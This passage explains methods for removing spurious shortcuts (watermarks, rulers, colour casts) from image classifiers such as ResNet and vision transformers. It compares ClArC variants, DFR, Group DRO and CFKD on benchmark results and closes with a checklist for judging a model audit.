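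The A-ClArC variant moves every image towards the average score of images *with* the feature. This makes the feature uninformative, and further training then teaches the network to ignore it. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network without editing the activations. It adds a penalty on (*h* · ∂*f*/∂*a*)², the squared sensitivity of the output to movement along *h*. It can apply the penalty only to selected classes, so the network can still use the feature where it is valid.

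### Retraining the last layer or adding counterfactuals

DFR assumes that the network has learned the valid features but that its last layer gives them too little weight. It retrains that layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every combination of spurious feature and label, so the smallest group limits the size of the set.

CFKD creates the missing cases:

1. A generative model makes counterfactuals of the training images.
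2. An expert decides whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, for example because only a watermark changed, the developers add it to the training data with its original label.
4. They fine-tune the network on the larger dataset.

CFKD needs no labels for the spurious feature, and it can work even if the feature and the label are perfectly correlated in the original data. But it takes a lot of an expert's time. With 1,000 images and four counterfactuals for each, an expert who needs five seconds per counterfactual would spend about five and a half hours on one round.

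### Results with known artifacts

Pahde and colleagues added a microscope circle, a timestamp or extra brightness to images, then corrected the networks that had learned to use these artifacts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test images, then on the same images with the artifact added to all. The "none" networks received the same fine-tuning but no correction. The reactive version of P-ClArC changes the activations only when an image meets a condition, such as appearing to contain the artifact.

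| Network and artifact | None | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, circle | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 | 86 / 76 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 | 97 / 96 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81 / 44 | – | 82 / 79 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| VGG16, circle | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 | 82 / 64 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 | 96 / 95 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
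| VGG16, brightness | 83 / 53 | – | 83 / 82 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| Vision transformer, circle | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 | 81 / 31 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 80 / 25 | – | 80 / 31 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 |

On the two convolutional networks, RR-ClArC removed almost all of the effect of the timestamp and the brightness. The circle was harder to correct, perhaps partly because it covers some of the image. RRR did best on VGG16, where masks derived automatically from heatmaps worked about as well as exact ones, with 70% to 73% accuracy on images with the circle. On ResNet50, accuracy was 43% to 44% with the automatic masks and 51% with exact ones.

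The ClArC methods hardly helped the vision transformers. Pahde and colleagues don't explain why, but they note that activations in the transformer's last layer, where they estimated the direction, can be negative and are harder to interpret. A developer who chose RR-ClArC for a transformer based only on the ResNet50 results would end up with a network almost as dependent on the circle as before.

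The penalty strength, λ, also needs tuning for each network. For RR-ClArC, the best λ on validation data was between 10⁹ and 5 × 10¹² for the convolutional networks on images, but only 10 to 50 for the transformers.

### Better heatmaps and better behaviour

A correction that trains on explanations should improve the explanations, so a better heatmap afterwards is weak evidence that the model has changed. The same experiments show how far the two can diverge. The next table compares the share of LRP relevance on the artifact with accuracy on images that contain it, before and after correction:

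| Network and artifact | Correction | Relevance on the artifact | Accuracy with the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, circle | RRR | 45% → 5% | 25% → 73% |
| ResNet50, circle | RRR | 55% → 53% | 28% → 51% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | RR-ClArC | 51% → 34% | 62% → 96% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | P-ClArC | 51% → 18% | 62% → 92% |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | RRR | 21% → 12% | 42% → 54% |

For VGG16, the heatmap and the accuracy improved together. For ResNet50 with the circle, accuracy rose by 23 points while the heatmap barely changed. For the transformer, the relevance on the timestamp nearly halved, but the model did not recover most of the lost accuracy. On the ECGs, RRR reduced false alarms from 43% to 32%, even though the share of relevance on the artifact rose from 48% to 57%.

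Internal scores can mislead in the same way. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity to the circle's concept direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The network presumably still detected the circle through other directions.

The saturated ink example from the section on attribution methods shows how a network could satisfy RRR without changing much. The penalty for the heavily inked image would be only about 0.001, although the output depends entirely on the ink. Anders and colleagues also cite work in which researchers deliberately altered networks so that the attribution maps became arbitrary while the predictions stayed the same. A penalty on attributions therefore can't guarantee a correction, and developers have to repeat the intervention test.

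### Correction with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections in a harder setting, where very few images break the association between feature and label. They used five collections, each with two classes:

| Collection | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
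| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | A hospital's colour cast |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Its size |

The researchers made two versions of each collection except Follicles, each version with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the feature agreed with the label in 98% of the images of each class. This left two minority groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split on the feature and only the other had the 98% association, so there was one such minority group. Follicles has only 1,507 images, so they kept its natural imbalance, in which the smallest group makes up about 8%.

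They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on each version and applied every correction to the same trained network. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images, rounded to whole percentages, when the methods that need group labels received the true ones. The last row is the plain average of the nine results.

| Collection | None | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
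|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 | 78 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1 | 2 | 43 | 14 | 65 | 84 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 41 | 42 | 43 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
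| Follicles | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Average | 22 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 61 | 63 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based methods, CFKD, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, generally did better than the others. On their main measure, the average accuracy over the four groups, one of these three came first in eight of the nine cases. In worst-group accuracy, only CFKD and RR-ClArC had an advantage, while P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO.

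A likely reason is that DFR and Group DRO have to learn from mistakes on the minority images, and the networks were making almost none. In most cases they had already memorised all 32 images in the DFR set, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. The exception was Follicles, where the network initially classified 81.6% of the 372 images in the DFR set correctly, and DFR reached the best worst-group accuracy. The explanation-based methods can learn from more than these mistakes, because RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the feature even on images that the network already classifies correctly, and CFKD adds new minority images.

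The comparison also favours CFKD in two ways. Its "expert" was a second network trained on data with equal groups, so CFKD indirectly had access to many more minority cases than its competitors. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender decided against this so that all methods would have the same data. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. These points don't make the results wrong, but a hospital whose expert makes mistakes should expect less from CFKD. Even with the ideal expert, CFKD reduced performance on the worst group in asymmetric Camelyon17.

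### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender also derived them by clustering relevance maps with SpRAy. They could use the results for only five of the nine versions. With these labels, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Collection | None | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 2 | 5 | 49 | 40 | 75 |
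| Squares, asymmetric | 12 | 45 | 56 | 32 | 74 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7 | 19 | 41 | 35 | 13 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42 | 58 | 39 | 32 | 35 |
| Follicles | 48 | 67 | 59 | 67 | 46 |

In 4 of these 20 results, the worst group did worse than with no correction at all.

SpRAy labelled the simple background in Squares almost perfectly but did poorly on subtler features. In symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images into a minority group that actually contained 10, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there. Ten images may be too few, and too different from each other, to form a recognisable cluster. The watermark's opacity also varied continuously, so there was no sharp boundary to find.

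Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. The researchers had to try many settings, inspect two-dimensional maps and outline the clusters by hand. They already knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their labels.

Label errors don't explain all of the results, though. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 75% with SpRAy's labels and 54% with the true ones. Such a large difference suggests that many of the smaller differences in both tables are noise.

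### Choosing a model with two validation images

Choosing the settings caused much of this noise. Every correction except CFKD produced many candidate networks, and Delzer and Bender kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two images, classifying one of them differently changes that average by 12.5 percentage points.

A candidate that is right about only 40% of minority cases still has a 16% chance of classifying both validation images correctly. If developers try 20 such candidates whose mistakes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will classify both correctly.

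When the researchers used SpRAy's labels for symmetric Smiling, the RR-ClArC network they selected using the validation images performed badly. The network ranked twelfth on those images was about as good as the best network from the true labels, so the correction had worked but the selection method missed it. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, a projection in the first layer worked best on the validation images, while one in the sixth worked best on the test images.

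Developers should reserve some of the rare cases for validation, even though this leaves fewer for training. With about 100 images per group, the margin of error for each group's accuracy would be at most 10 percentage points.

### Collateral damage and the next shortcut

A correction can also remove valid features. In the worst case Pahde and colleagues report, P-ClArC cut VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. These images had no inserted circle to remove, but P-ClArC changes every image.

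In the ruler example, an image with no ruler and a very irregular border might have activations (1, 7) and therefore a score of 5. P-ClArC subtracts 3*h* and leaves (−1.4, 5.2). This weakens a sign of melanoma and gives the ruler unit a negative value that the later layers may never have received before. The reactive version left most clean images unchanged and kept accuracy at 84%. Fine-tuning after the projection, as Delzer and Bender did, also allows the later layers to adapt. With either approach, developers should compare accuracy on clean cases before and after the correction, separately for each class.

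Removing one spurious feature may also make another more useful to the model. Delzer and Bender found two candidate features by accident. In symmetric Camelyon17, some images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In Blond, it often grouped them by background colour instead of sex. A network that can no longer use the colour cast could still use the bar, and worst-group accuracy might not reveal this, because the groups were defined by hospital and disease. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background, so they couldn't measure how much their networks relied on either.

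Pahde and colleagues treat correction as a cycle: developers look for shortcuts, correct one, measure the result and search again. The new search should cover the whole model, because checking only the old feature would miss a shortcut that replaced it. Reusing the old clusters would miss it too, since they describe the model before the correction. The final test should also use cases that were not used to choose the correction.

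### A checklist for judging an audit

Someone who did not take part in an audit can judge it by asking these questions:

1. Did the auditors write down the task, the valid reasons for a prediction and the suspected features before they looked at any explanations? The suspects should include details of how people collected and processed the data.
2. How did they choose the cases they explained? The report should give the number for each label, site and type of error. A few striking heatmaps are only illustrations.
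3. Did they change each suspected feature and compare the effect with that of a control change? A bright area on a heatmap can't replace this test, before or after a correction.
4. Does the report give accuracy for every combination of feature and label, with the number of cases? A worst-group accuracy based on two images means almost nothing.
5. Did they test the model on data from a source that supplied no training data, with both labels present? They should also say whether the suspected feature might predict the label there too.
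6. If they corrected the model, what became worse, and did they search for shortcuts again afterwards?
7. Which doubts remain? If the auditors of a skin model tested plasters and rulers but had no images from a second camera, the report should say that the camera's tint is untested, so that a clinic with different equipment knows what to check first.
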